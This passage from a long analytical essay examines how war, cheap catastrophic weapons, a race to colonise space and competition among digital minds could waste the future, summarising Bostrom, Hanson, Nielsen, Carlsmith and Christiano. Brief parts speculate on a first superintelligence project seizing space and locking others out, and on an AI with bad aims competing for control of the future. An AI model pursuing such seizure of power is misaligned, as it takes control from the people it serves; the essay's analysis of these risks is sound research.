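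Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, reach the related conclusion that greater capability won't produce cooperation by itself. They point out that developers mostly train AI on targets that don't react, such as fixed sets of test questions, whereas rivals adapt. A system that exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour gives them a reason to change it, and Trivedi and colleagues expect more capable systems to provoke sharper changes. One of their examples is pricing algorithms that have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. This shows that systems can do their jobs well and leave the public worse off, but it isn't evidence that they would fight each other, since the algorithms were, if anything, cooperating at their customers' expense.

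Superintelligence would probably make the problem of shifting power worse. In the example above, a rise in the odds of winning from 60% to 68% within a year was enough to make war rational. Ordinary economic growth rarely moves the odds that fast, but a power whose AI systems had sped up its weapons research might do it. Computer chips would also resemble the mountain pass, because a power that received them in a settlement could use them to get stronger and then reopen the settlement. A rising power could try to reassure its rivals by giving away some of its new strength, which is how Fearon interprets the old European custom of territorial compensation, but giving a rival its best AI would be risky.

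New weapons might also bring back the advantage of striking first. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. In the real Cold War, both superpowers had reasonably secure means of retaliation by the mid-1960s, and nuclear strategists widely credit this with keeping the peace. Without those means, he argues, mutual fear could easily have set off an all-out war. He lists AI and huge swarms of killer drones among the technologies that might create a similar danger.

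Military rivalry is also expensive in peacetime. Bostrom estimates that eliminating all or most nuclear weapons could have saved the Cold War superpowers more than ten trillion dollars. An arms race can also make war more attractive. Suppose A and B agree to split resources worth 100 into shares of 60 and 40, but each has to spend 12 on weapons to deter the other from breaking the agreement. That leaves them with 48 and 28, less than the 50 and 30 they could expect from a war that permanently ended the rivalry.

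It is less clear that such wars would destroy most of the future's value, as the second premise requires. War in the first example destroys a fifth of the prize, which is a terrible waste but leaves four fifths. More destructive wars also widen the range of possible deals. If each side would lose 60 by fighting, A could expect nothing from war and B less than nothing, so any division would be better. The main dangers are then gambles like the final demand above, and weapons that spare whoever strikes first.

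Even a small yearly risk of war adds up if it never ends, and the total risk grows quickly with the number of powers. Two powers form one pair, and ten form forty-five. If each pair independently had a 0.1% chance of war each year, two powers would have about a 10% chance of at least one war in a century, and ten would have about a 99% chance. These figures are invented, but they suggest why Bostrom's claim about unsolvable problems concerns a large number of independent agencies. A world of two or three superintelligent powers might stay peaceful for a very long time.

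### Weapons for small groups

The main danger in Bostrom's essay is a weapon that a few people could build, and peace between the great powers would not protect anyone from it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. It turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. No government could have collected all the glass and metal in the world, and sooner or later extortionists, fanatics and curious people would have destroyed many cities.

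Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

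Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to devastate civilisation even under threat of punishment, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Reducing their number would help surprisingly little, because nobody knows how many culprits a new weapon would need. If that number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning four powers of ten, halving the number of willing culprits lowers the danger by only about 7.5%, which fits Bostrom's estimate of 5–10%.

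He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade, which is a lower bar than the second premise sets. Humanity could recover from devastation on that scale, so the hypothesis could be true without most of the future's value being at stake.

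In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) describes "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary small group do catastrophic damage. He expects that people will one day discover some and that superintelligence will greatly speed up their discovery. Building machines that obey their users would not be enough to prevent such damage, because the user might be a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried to acquire weapons of mass destruction in the 1980s and 1990s.

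### Policing the world

Bostrom considers several gentler measures, such as restricting dangerous materials and slowing the riskiest research, and finds that none offers general protection. He argues that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. He illustrates this policing with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI systems screen the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world output.

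Policing within each state would not stop states from attacking each other, and Bostrom thinks it might make such wars more likely. Global governance would have to prevent them by banning the weapons and inspecting everyone, or by keeping an arsenal of its own. It would also have to deal with any state that refused to watch its citizens, since a pandemic could start in one badly policed country. He notes that, for this danger alone, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency, which would be very close to a singleton.

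He does not recommend any of this. He notes that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and says that his argument is one reason to build it but does not settle whether it would be good overall. But he doubts that it is safe to wait until a black ball appears, because building a reliable system would take years and there might be only days of warning. One option is to build the capacity in advance and leave most of it switched off, although even this would make oppression more likely.

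The case for a singleton is weaker for cheap weapons than for war between powers. Every government has a selfish reason to stop its own citizens from releasing a plague, because the plague would kill its people too. A government that disarms while its rival does not may lose everything, but policing its laboratories makes it somewhat safer even if its rival does not do the same. Three superintelligent powers could perhaps each police a third of the world and press the smaller states within their reach to cooperate. They would still have to trust each other's policing, and a power might exempt its own weapons laboratories.

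Some people doubt that the danger is growing. Hanson replied in "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm with guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that extreme cases are a bad basis for policy. The lack of a trend is some evidence against a gradual rise in the danger, but little evidence against a sudden one like the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, which data on bomb damage up to 1944 would not have predicted.

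Nielsen takes the danger more seriously than Hanson does but is much more reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) proposes a rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. Nielsen regards the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum. He says it isn't at all clear that any benefit would be worth living under the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes, and he suspects there are other ways out.

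Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that how vulnerable the world is depends partly on its institutions. For example, people made fire less dangerous by changing building materials, writing fire codes and installing alarms, rather than by inventing a safe match. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Similar work might make a world with dangerous biology much safer without monitoring everyone.

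Nielsen still thinks some surveillance will be necessary, since people can't respond to threats they don't see. But a system that relies on trusted authorities has a single point of failure, and he calls it a recipe for authoritarianism. He would like "provably beneficial" surveillance, with limits built into the technology so that the people in charge cannot simply ignore them. For example, a company that makes DNA to order could check a customer's request against a list of dangerous sequences while the request stayed encrypted, and an inspector could confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. He admits that nobody yet knows how to build a whole system like this.

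## The race to colonise space

Independent powers could waste much of the future's resources without ever attacking each other. If whoever reaches a star first may keep it, each power has a reason to hurry, and the resources it uses to go faster can't be used for anything else. Bostrom cites one economic model as evidence that this would happen without a singleton.

Hanson (1998) built the model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* to help explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. Hanson assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars. That is a narrower assumption than the absence of a singleton, because several powers might enforce claims without one. The paper lists property rights and other coordination among colonies as subjects for later research.

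### How the model works

Hanson treats space as almost empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A probe, or "seed", lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches its own probes. Colonists choose how long to stay before launching, how far and how fast to send the probes, and how well to harden them against dust and cosmic rays. An oasis belongs to whoever lands there first.

Suppose a colony has been at its star for *s* years. After paying for a launch site, it has resources *R*(*s*), which grow with time. Each probe costs *C*, and faster or tougher probes cost more, so the colony can launch *N* = *R*(*s*)/*C* of them. Many don't survive the flight. If *A* is the number of probes that must set out for one to survive a crossing of distance *x*, on average, the expected number of survivors from one colony is

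*G* = *N*/*A* = *R*(*s*)/(*C* × *A*)

A generation is the time from one landing to the next. If probes travel a distance *x* between colonies at speed *v*, a generation lasts *T* = *s* + *x*/*v* years, where *s* includes the time needed to slow down and land. A line of colonies therefore advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*.

Now suppose that *G* is 2 at the frontier, so that the number of colonies doubles in each generation. Some colonies could launch a little earlier. They would have fewer probes, but as long as *G* stayed above 1, their line would survive and pull ahead. Eventually their descendants would form the frontier, and the colonies that waited longer would find the stars ahead of them taken. This can happen repeatedly until the colonies at the frontier maximise *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more. Hanson calls the resulting speed *w*.

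At that speed *G* is exactly 1, so a colony might launch a trillion probes and, on average, only one would found a new colony. Colonies use all the growth that could have supported a larger or happier population to stay in front. This can happen even if the first colonists don't want it. Hanson's argument requires only that colonists' values vary or change, that colonies are free to act on them, and that rival waves start far enough away to give selection time to work. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson identifies the losers as those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate.

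The frontier's speed has a simple formula. Let *g* be the rate at which a colony is growing when it launches, and *m* the rate at which flight destroys probes, per light year. Then

1/*w* = 1/*v* + *m*/*g*

The left side is the number of years the frontier takes to advance one light year. On the right, 1/*v* is the flying time and *m*/*g* is the time colonies need to grow back what they lose on the way.

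Tough probes are extremely valuable in this model. If the risk per light year is constant and one probe in a trillion survives a crossing, halving that risk lets one in a million survive. In Hanson's example, a trillion plain probes are worth a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating.

Most colonies end up behind the frontier, where some stars already have owners. For them Hanson uses a second equation:

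*U* = *G* × *Q* × *U*′

Here *U* is the value of landing at a particular place and time, *Q* is the chance that a surviving probe finds its target still free, and *U*′ is the value of landing there. Colonists choose whatever maximises *U*. If the whole pattern moves outwards as a steady wave, each generation falls further behind, stays longer at its star and puts less weight on being near the front. But each generation still tries to keep up, so few colonists remain far behind for long.

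In Hanson's model, frontier colonists use only resources that allow fast growth. Hanson compares the outcome to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Catching most of a star's light or mining its mass may take too long to be worthwhile for these colonists, which is how Hanson reconciles a past wave of colonists with a survey of 230 nearby stars in which matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. A slower wave with other aims could later use what the first one left. This weakens the model as support for the second premise, that failures to coordinate could destroy most of the future's value, because the loss depends on how much of a galaxy's value lies in the resources the first wave uses and on who comes afterwards.

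There is no observational evidence for the model yet. Hanson says it implies a wall of new colonisation at some distance from us and a local shortage of the resources that support rapid growth, but in 1998 nobody had looked for either carefully enough to test the model.

### A colony that saves and a colony that burns

To illustrate this selection, suppose stars are 10 light years apart. Every colony starts with enough resources for one probe and doubles them each year. Probes fly at half the speed of light, and one in 1,024 survives the crossing. The burners launch everything as soon as they can expect one probe to survive. The savers keep half their resources for their own lives, so they wait a year longer.

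| | Burners | Savers |
|---|---|---|
| Years at each star | 10 | 11 |
| Resources at launch, in probes | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Probes launched | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Resources kept, in probes | 0 | 1,024 |
| Years in flight | 20 | 20 |
| Years per generation | 30 | 31 |
| Average speed, as a share of light speed | 33.3% | 32.3% |

Neither line dies out, because each colony founds one more on average. But the burners gain a year at every hop, so after 100 hops they are a century ahead and already own every star the savers were heading for. Hanson's formula gives the burners the same speed. Both *g* and *m* are about 0.69 here, so 1/*w* = 2 + 1 = 3, and the frontier moves at a third of the speed of light.

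The burners give up half of the resources they could have had at each star to travel about 3% faster. Even colonies that kept 99% of their resources would wait less than seven extra years at each star and travel about 18% slower than the burners. If everyone saved, together they could have nearly all the stars and most of the resources. But those who save lose out to those who burn, because the first to arrive takes everything.

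Burning might also do less harm than the table suggests. If the burners left one probe's worth of resources behind, and the star still had plenty of raw material, the people who stayed could regain everything in ten years. Burning ruins a star only if it uses up something that cannot be replaced. Hanson's colonists do use up some such resources, since they launch when growth is slowing and the easiest resources are running out.

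### How much speed can anyone buy?

The speed of light limits how far extra resources can speed up colonisation. In the example, better engines could cut the crossing from 20 years to just over 10, but the colonies would still need ten years to grow, so the frontier could never move faster than half the speed of light. A probe also needs about three and a half times as much energy to reach 99.9% of light speed as to reach 99%, and the extra speed saves only about a month on a crossing of 10 light years. On a crossing of a billion light years it saves about nine million years, so a racer who cared only about arriving first might still use the extra energy.

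Sending probes to other galaxies may take little energy compared with what a star provides. Forethought estimates that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach, and calculates that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of light speed would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. This minimum leaves out losses in the launcher and whatever the probes need in order to stop. But even a million times the minimum would be less than half a year of the Sun's output, and the Sun will shine for billions of years.

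According to a summary in the forum post *Relativistic Colonization*, *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, similarly argues that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe could then copy itself and send the copies to every star there. The plan collects the energy with a swarm of solar panels made from the planet Mercury. In a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a contributor who had replicated the calculation put the construction time at about 36 years. The contributor objected that the plan leaves out refining materials and building infrastructure, but also thought that five years to build the solar collectors was too long for a world with advanced AI. Either correction would change when colonisation could start much more than the share of the Sun's energy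 it would use.

If these estimates are roughly right, they weaken Hanson's result in two ways. Nobody would have to consume most of a star to reach the others, and selection would have far fewer generations to work on. *Space races*, a later paper that compares the two models, points out that Hanson's short hops imply many generations, while long-range settlement needs only a few. In the example above, the burners gained a century over 100 hops, but they would gain only two years over two hops.

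Even if launching probes takes few resources, rival powers still have an incentive to race. A power that devoted a year of the Sun's output to probes could send about two million times as much mass at 99% of light speed as Forethought's minimum, and some of the extra probes might arrive where a rival's single probe had failed. *Space races* acknowledges that competition could change the colonists' strategies, because the long-range plan was not designed for speed. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls the size of the waste "pretty unclear", since nobody knows how feasible it is to harvest most of a star's energy quickly and put it into probes. Forethought thinks the race could, in the worst case, consume much of the possible value. On present estimates, however, a race seems more likely to determine who owns the stars than to use up most of them.

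### How many racers?

The model also assumes many independent colonists, and there may be few. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests, with the caveat that this is speculative, that the first project to build superintelligence might seize the resources of space and block everyone else, leaving no one to race. A milder version could come sooner. In November 2026 Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter introduced a podcast on why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to lock rivals out. The podcast also covers how rivals might respond, for example by jamming, hacking or striking launch sites. A contest over space could therefore turn into one of the wars described in the previous section before any probe left for another star.

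Even with several founders, the colonies might not develop the differences that selection requires. In October 2000 Hal Finney, a computer scientist who debated the paper with Hanson on a mailing list, doubted that an intelligent being would set out to burn everything. He thought it more plausible that ordinary colonisation would gradually turn into a race. But he asked why the founders could not prevent this by locking certain principles into their daughter colonies, which would be engineered systems, not animals subject to mutation. If founders can do that reliably, Hanson's assumption that values vary or change is false within each founder's territory, though the founders might still race each other.

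Hanson (2008) made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour "during a crucial era". He pointed out that genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but that there is little coordination on larger scales. His 2008 account is much more conditional than Bostrom's summary of the 1998 model, because he held that the wildfire would happen if coordination failed but left open whether it would fail.

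### Catching those who jump ahead

In March 1998 Wei Dai, another participant in the mailing-list discussion, proposed that colonists in the same area could enforce claims once they had set out. Hanson replied that without property rights the frontier already moves as fast as anyone can sustain, so any enforced limit must slow it down. Colonists who break the limit then get ahead, and the resources needed to catch them rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Hanson called them "sooners", after the settlers who entered Oklahoma before the official start of the land rush in 1889.

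The hypothetical colonies show why making up lost time becomes so much harder as the gap grows. A pursuer that has to make up one year must launch after nine years instead of ten, when it has 512 probes and can expect only half a survivor on average. To make up ten years, it would have to launch its first probe immediately, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of arriving.

Wei Dai also suggested that if each region were under one authority, the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders, and the interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that they would stay that way for very long, but conceded that someone would have to model it to find out. If Dai is right, the waste depends on how much of space lies near a border, so a few large powers would waste much less than millions of small ones.

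### Why a deal before departure is easier

If a race to colonise space would destroy what every racer wants, they all have a reason to prefer a slower, shared expansion, except any who value expansion for its own sake. Like the two arming powers in the first section, the racers need a way to trust each other, and trust becomes much harder with distance.

While everyone lives in one solar system, messages travel within hours (about four to Neptune), and inspectors can visit every large launch site. Between galaxies, the delays are too long for ordinary enforcement. Forethought imagines a bargain between someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy, in which each promises to use some resources as the other wishes. If the partner in Andromeda cheats, the one on Earth keeps the bargain for about two million years before finding out. News of the cheating might take even longer to reach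 the cheater's other trading partners.

Selection is another reason to settle the matter early. By the end of Hanson's process, frontier colonists mainly value whatever keeps them at the frontier. The people who launched the first probes might have welcomed a speed limit, but their distant descendants at the frontier would not, because any lineages that accepted one would have fallen behind.

Hanson's model suggests there may be time to negotiate. If the risk in flight is constant, colonists at the frontier do not launch until growth at home starts to slow. Hanson infers that, to the extent that the earliest colonists behave like those at the frontier, they would not leave the solar system in earnest before then. After a takeoff, however, this delay could be short. Humanity's energy use would have to double about 44 times to equal the Sun's output, which would take 44 years if it doubled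 every year but less than four if it doubled every month.

The race inside the solar system would start earlier, and it might matter as much. Forethought compares it to the expansion of Russia, which increased its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and still benefits from that land. A country that took the resources of asteroids and planets first could dominate the others without fighting them or making them poorer. Like the mountain pass in the previous section, those resources would also shift the balance of power, so the others would have good reason to doubt any later promise of restraint. Forethought therefore wants robust international agreements well in advance. A deal is probably easiest while nobody knows who will lead, because a power that already controls nearly all launches has less to gain from sharing than one that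 still fears falling behind.

### A guard on every probe

Since punishment would arrive too late, Forethought proposes sending enforcement with the colonists. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which would keep a decisive strategic advantage inside its colony. Forethought takes the idea from the space governance supplement to *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The nightwatchman would stop new probes from leaving without a copy of itself on board or if they broke rules against racing, but would otherwise let the inhabitants govern themselves. It could also enforce contracts between distant stars. People might have to delay departure until they had agreed on the rules and knew what technology the nightwatchmen would face.

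Several powers could set this up by treaty, without a singleton at the start. Once in place, though, the system would look much like the machine in Bostrom's note that enforces a few background rules, because one code would apply everywhere and nobody in any colony could overrule the code's guard.

Badly chosen rules would be very hard to correct. Identical machine guards could all share the same flaw, but using many designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought expects that the guards might have to monitor every large industrial facility in each star system. It says it would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only the narrow code.

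Forethought also calls for complete reliability. If guards in 10 billion galaxies each had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, about ten would fail. For some dangers, such as a weapon that could destroy everything within reach, one failure would be too many. Preventing a race can tolerate some failures, because a colony that broke the rules deep inside settled space would have no free stars nearby to race for. The failures that matter are those near the frontier while it is still moving.

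Hanson has since become more worried about strong world government as a remedy. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on Hanson's blog, predicts that such a government would see independent colonies as a threat to everything it regulates, including competition, population and changes in values. Distant colonists could not take part in its decisions without slowing them drastically, and a single group that escaped and kept expanding could undo all its other successes. Hanson thinks the government may be strongly tempted to ban interstellar colonisation beyond some manageable distance. A ban would prevent the race but give up nearly all the stars. It would also leave the government at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expanding alien civilisation. Hanson expects our descendants to meet one in roughly a billion years, if they last that long.

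## Competition among digital minds and the loss of what people value

Even if the powers that remain after the takeoff never fought and had divided the stars by treaty, they would still compete for customers, workers and influence. Over a long time, this competition could turn them into something none of their founders wanted. Assadi's example of farming shows how such a change can happen without anyone making a mistake.

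Early farmers ate worse than hunter-gatherers but outnumbered them, so they won the fights over land and farming spread almost everywhere. Jared Diamond, a writer on prehistory, called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. A band that foresaw this and refused to farm would have lost its land to neighbours who farmed.

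### Unchosen futures and bad ones

Assadi calls a future that competition imposes in this way an "evolutionary future". The term does not cover compromises. If three powers agree on a division of space that none of them likes best, they have still chosen it. He also excludes extinction, because almost every extinction risk involves some failure to cooperate, and the term would otherwise cover nearly everything.

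A future that nobody chose can still be good. Farming fed the cities where people later developed vaccines and wrote novels, and few people today would go back to life before it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for the bad cases, in which competition permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could have become. The second premise, that failures to coordinate could destroy most of the future's value, is about these cases.

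Assadi describes two ways competition could permanently shape the future. If invention eventually stops, the practices winning at that point may win forever. Competition could also change what the actors want, so a later chance to take control might not help, because the people taking it would already have the values competition gave them. For example, a council of farmers in 2000 BC, offered the chance to undo farming, might well have voted to keep it.

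### Copying until the income runs out

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) and chapter 11 of his *Superintelligence* describe how competition could transform a world of digital minds. A digital mind is a program that can do the mental work of a person, for example by simulating a particular person's brain in detail. Anyone with a spare computer could copy one.

Suppose a digital accountant earns $10 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Its owner gains $9 an hour by making a copy, and so does every other owner, so they keep making copies until accountants' pay falls close to $1. A human accountant can't live on that. As *Superintelligence 17* summarises Bostrom's chapter, human wages would settle around the price of the machine substitute, perhaps below subsistence. Bostrom compares people with horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful for centuries, but then cars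 and tractors replaced them, and the number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million in the early 1950s.

The economist Tyler Cowen expects that smart machines will always complement some human workers. He thinks rich people who work well with the machines will employ others as something like personal servants and motivational coaches. In her notes on the chapter, Grace acknowledges that machines have mostly raised wages so far. But once a machine can do everything a person can, she finds it hard to imagine a person earning more than the machine costs to run. In that case, the servants and coaches Cowen describes would keep their jobs only if their employers insisted on a human.

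Unlike horses, people can own things. In Bostrom's scenario, the owners of capital, which includes the machines, receive all of the enormous income. Someone with a few shares might therefore be very rich despite having no chance of a job. The loss of wages alone wouldn't ruin the future if property were spread widely enough. The more serious problem is how fast digital minds can multiply.

A population that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. If each mind used a kilowatt, the descendants of a single mind would need the Sun's entire output after about six and a half years. Nobody is likely to build computers that fast. Copying a program is much easier than building a machine to run it, so the supply of machines would limit the number of minds, and each mind's income would fall towards the cost of running it.

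Colonising space would not remove the limit for long. In the comments under *Superintelligence 17*, one reader suggested that people could stay ahead of population growth by spreading through the universe. Another replied that the accessible volume grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially. If the frontier moves outwards at a constant speed, the volume behind it grows at a yearly rate of 3/*t*, where *t* is the number of years since expansion began. That is 30% a year after 10 years, but only 0.3% after 1,000. Even a population that doubled once a century would be growing faster than its territory after about 430 years.

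The rules for sharing income affect how soon minds become poor and which ones do. Suppose 100 minds share an income of 1,000 equally, so each gets 10, and running a mind costs 1. If one of them makes 99 copies of itself, there are 199 minds and each gets about 5. The copier's family now collects about 500 and spends 100 on running costs, while everyone else's income has halved. Copying stays profitable until there are 1,000 minds, each with just enough to run. But if parents have to support copies out of their own money, a mind with an income of 10 can afford a family of ten at most, and the other 99 minds keep their 10 each. Bostrom's chapter offers this second rule as a way to avoid the poverty that results from the first.

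The second rule would be hard to reconcile with some common political ideals. One reader of *Superintelligence 17* pointed out that many people want everyone to have the vote, almost everyone to be free to reproduce, and no one to be able to buy an election. A society could not have all three if a rich mind could make a million copies of itself the week before an election.

### What selection removes

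When income is close to running costs, small differences in how minds spend it decide which kinds remain. Suppose two kinds of mind do the same work, but one spends a little of its income on music and the other doesn't, so the second leaves 10% more copies each month. If they start out equally common, the second kind outnumbers the first by more than three to one after a year and by about 90,000 to one after ten years. This can happen even if the total population stays the same.

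Bostrom worries that digital minds may have no competitive reason to keep many of the things people enjoy, such as art and humour. These may have spread among our ancestors partly because they took a lot of effort or resources and were hard to fake, and so showed health, skill or wealth. Digital minds could prove such things more easily, for instance by letting an auditor inspect their accounts.

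A reader of *Superintelligence 17* asked why men don't already court women with a certificate of wealth from an accounting firm, if such proof could replace lavish displays. Grace answered that the first man to try it would look odd, which sends a bad signal. Another reader thought that expensive taste also shows culture, which a bank statement doesn't. Both replies suggest that displays can survive after a cheaper proof exists. But the replies rely on human habits, which digital minds might not share, and on people who can afford the waste.

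Consciousness could disappear in a similar way. Bostrom imagines minds that hand over more and more of their work to specialised modules that anyone can buy. If the cheapest arrangement of modules had no conscious experience, competition would favour it. The result might be a thriving economy with nobody to enjoy it, which Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children". Assadi compares this kind of loss to whales losing their feet.

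Nobody knows whether competition could remove consciousness. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who spoke in 2025 about whether goodness can survive competition, regards it as an open question whether any intelligent agent that models itself and the world would be conscious. If every such agent would be, competition could not remove consciousness without also removing the ability to do the work.

Competition might preserve consciousness but make conscious experience worse. Assadi suggests that digital minds might evolve to take more joy in their work, or to be more afraid of underperforming. Either trait could make them good workers, so high economic output would not rule out a world full of frightened minds.

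### Hanson's more cheerful version

Hanson takes a more favorable view of a world with many poor minds. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by "ems", emulations of human brains. Employers make huge numbers of copies of the few hundred most productive people, wages fall close to the cost of running an em, and the economy doubles every month or so. Ems work for most of their waking hours. They are poor, but they need never be hungry or ill, and a comfortable virtual house costs very little compared with the computing power needed to run an em. Hanson also notes that most humans who ever lived were poor and that many of them thought life worth living. Trillions of such lives could add up to a great deal of good.

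That conclusion depends on ems being conscious, and it may matter less to people who object to inequality or to a life spent mostly at work. Hanson doesn't expect every detail to come true. The harder problem is that ems might not keep resembling the people they were copied from. Once engineers understand emulated brains well enough to edit them, an em with fewer distractions can undercut the original, and Bostrom's process starts. Hanson thought the age of ems might last only a year or two of ordinary time before something stranger took over.

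For someone who cares about total welfare over the whole future, the ems' own happiness matters less than the values they would pass on, because later generations could be vastly larger. On this view, if a contented em economy left space to unconscious successors, its happiness would be brief and nearly all possible future welfare would be lost.

### Races everyone loses and races someone wants

Carlsmith separates labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about, which usually go together today. When parents hire a security guard, for example, the parents supply the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith thinks that in the long run human labour will be uncompetitive at almost everything. Human values might still be competitive if capable AI systems earn money and defend territory for people who spend the proceeds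 on whatever they like.

Carlsmith then distinguishes two ways in which competition could still defeat good values. In some races, every party ends up worse off than it needed to be, as in an ordinary arms race or the race to burn through stars in Hanson's 1998 model. All the parties would welcome a deal that stopped the race, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help them make one. In other races, one party gets what it wants. Carlsmith's example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

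The arms race in the first section shows the difference. Both powers score 1 when both arm and 3 when both refrain, so a deal helps both. Now suppose B loves weapons for their own sake, and scores 4 when it arms and 0 when it doesn't. B would lose 4 points under mutual restraint. An agency that took 2 points from anyone who armed would no longer deter B, because B would still score 2 by arming. The agency would have to take more than 4 points or remove the weapons itself.

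Some deals might still be possible. An agent that wants only to expand should prefer an agreed half of a galaxy to a war that destroyed most of it, for the reasons Fearon gives. The only term it would refuse is a limit on how quickly it uses its half. Whether its neighbours could safely enjoy their own half would then depend on how many resources it takes to defend.

Carlsmith has since had doubts about the word "locust", because it makes the agent sound like a pest, and suggested "power maximiser" instead. Such values can develop gradually. Competition rewards agents that come to want the means to their goals as ends in themselves. A foundation might start investing to pay for concerts and, after a century of hiring the best investors, no longer care about the concerts.

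### Copying the competitor's strategy

Good values might not be a disadvantage in competition. Paul Christiano calls this idea the strategy-stealing assumption, after an argument from the mathematics of games. In the board game Hex, an extra piece never hurts the player who owns it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could therefore make any opening move and then use that strategy to win, so the second player can't have one.

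*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019) discusses the assumption that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has a matching strategy that would win it similar influence. This influence has to be flexible, meaning that the group can later use it for whatever it decides is worthwhile. If a hundred groups of equal size share the world, an AI with bad aims runs one of them, and the other 99 can match its strategy, then each group should expect about 1% of the future's resources, and people should end up with about 99%. An AI that wants only paperclips and a group that wants human happiness would behave in the same way until the very end, when the AI would make paperclips and the group would create happy people.

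Carl Shulman made a related argument about space. He imagined a race between "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the stars with people leading rich and happy lives, and "Locusts", who only want to spread. The Eudaimonians can also spread at nearly top speed, then start creating happy lives once there is nothing left to reach. A self-copying probe already has to carry a great deal of information about engineering and navigation, so an instruction to create happy lives at the end adds almost nothing. Shulman guesses that it might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. Over a journey of 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, much less than either side would lose to accidents along the way.

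In an endless universe, even that handicap would eventually be fatal, because faster probes would surround the slower ones. But the expansion of space puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, so the race ends. Like Finney, Shulman expects harmful mutation to be much rarer in digital probes than in animals.

The savers in the previous section lost to the burners because they kept half of their resources at every star. Shulman's Eudaimonians would burn as much as anyone until the race was nearly over, and save only when speed no longer mattered. They would still lose whatever they burned on the way, so the argument mainly concerns who gets the stars and leaves open how much of them is left. One reader objected that this strategy needs a lot of foresight and self-control. Another replied that programming patience into a probe is easier than finding a patient human.

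Christiano argued in 2013 that we should expect a good future. People who care about distant generations have a reason to save, reinvest and shape their successors, so over time they should gain influence at the expense of those who live for the present. On this view, selection favours patience more than selfishness. The paper *Should we expect the future to be good* disputes all three premises of this argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain whether the future will be good. Among other things, it questions whether people with our values will have disproportionate influence, and whether they would succeed in making the future go well if they did.

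In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 blog post, Hanson writes that people may decide not to compete and be content with the values and resources they have, but they must then accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking share of what anyone does. Even building a useful bridge shrinks that share if the effort reduces the long-term reproduction of the tendencies that led someone to build it. This is compatible with Shulman's argument, because the Eudaimonians win their share only by postponing everything they care about. Parents who want their own children to have a pleasant life this century can't do that, because they have to use some of their resources now.

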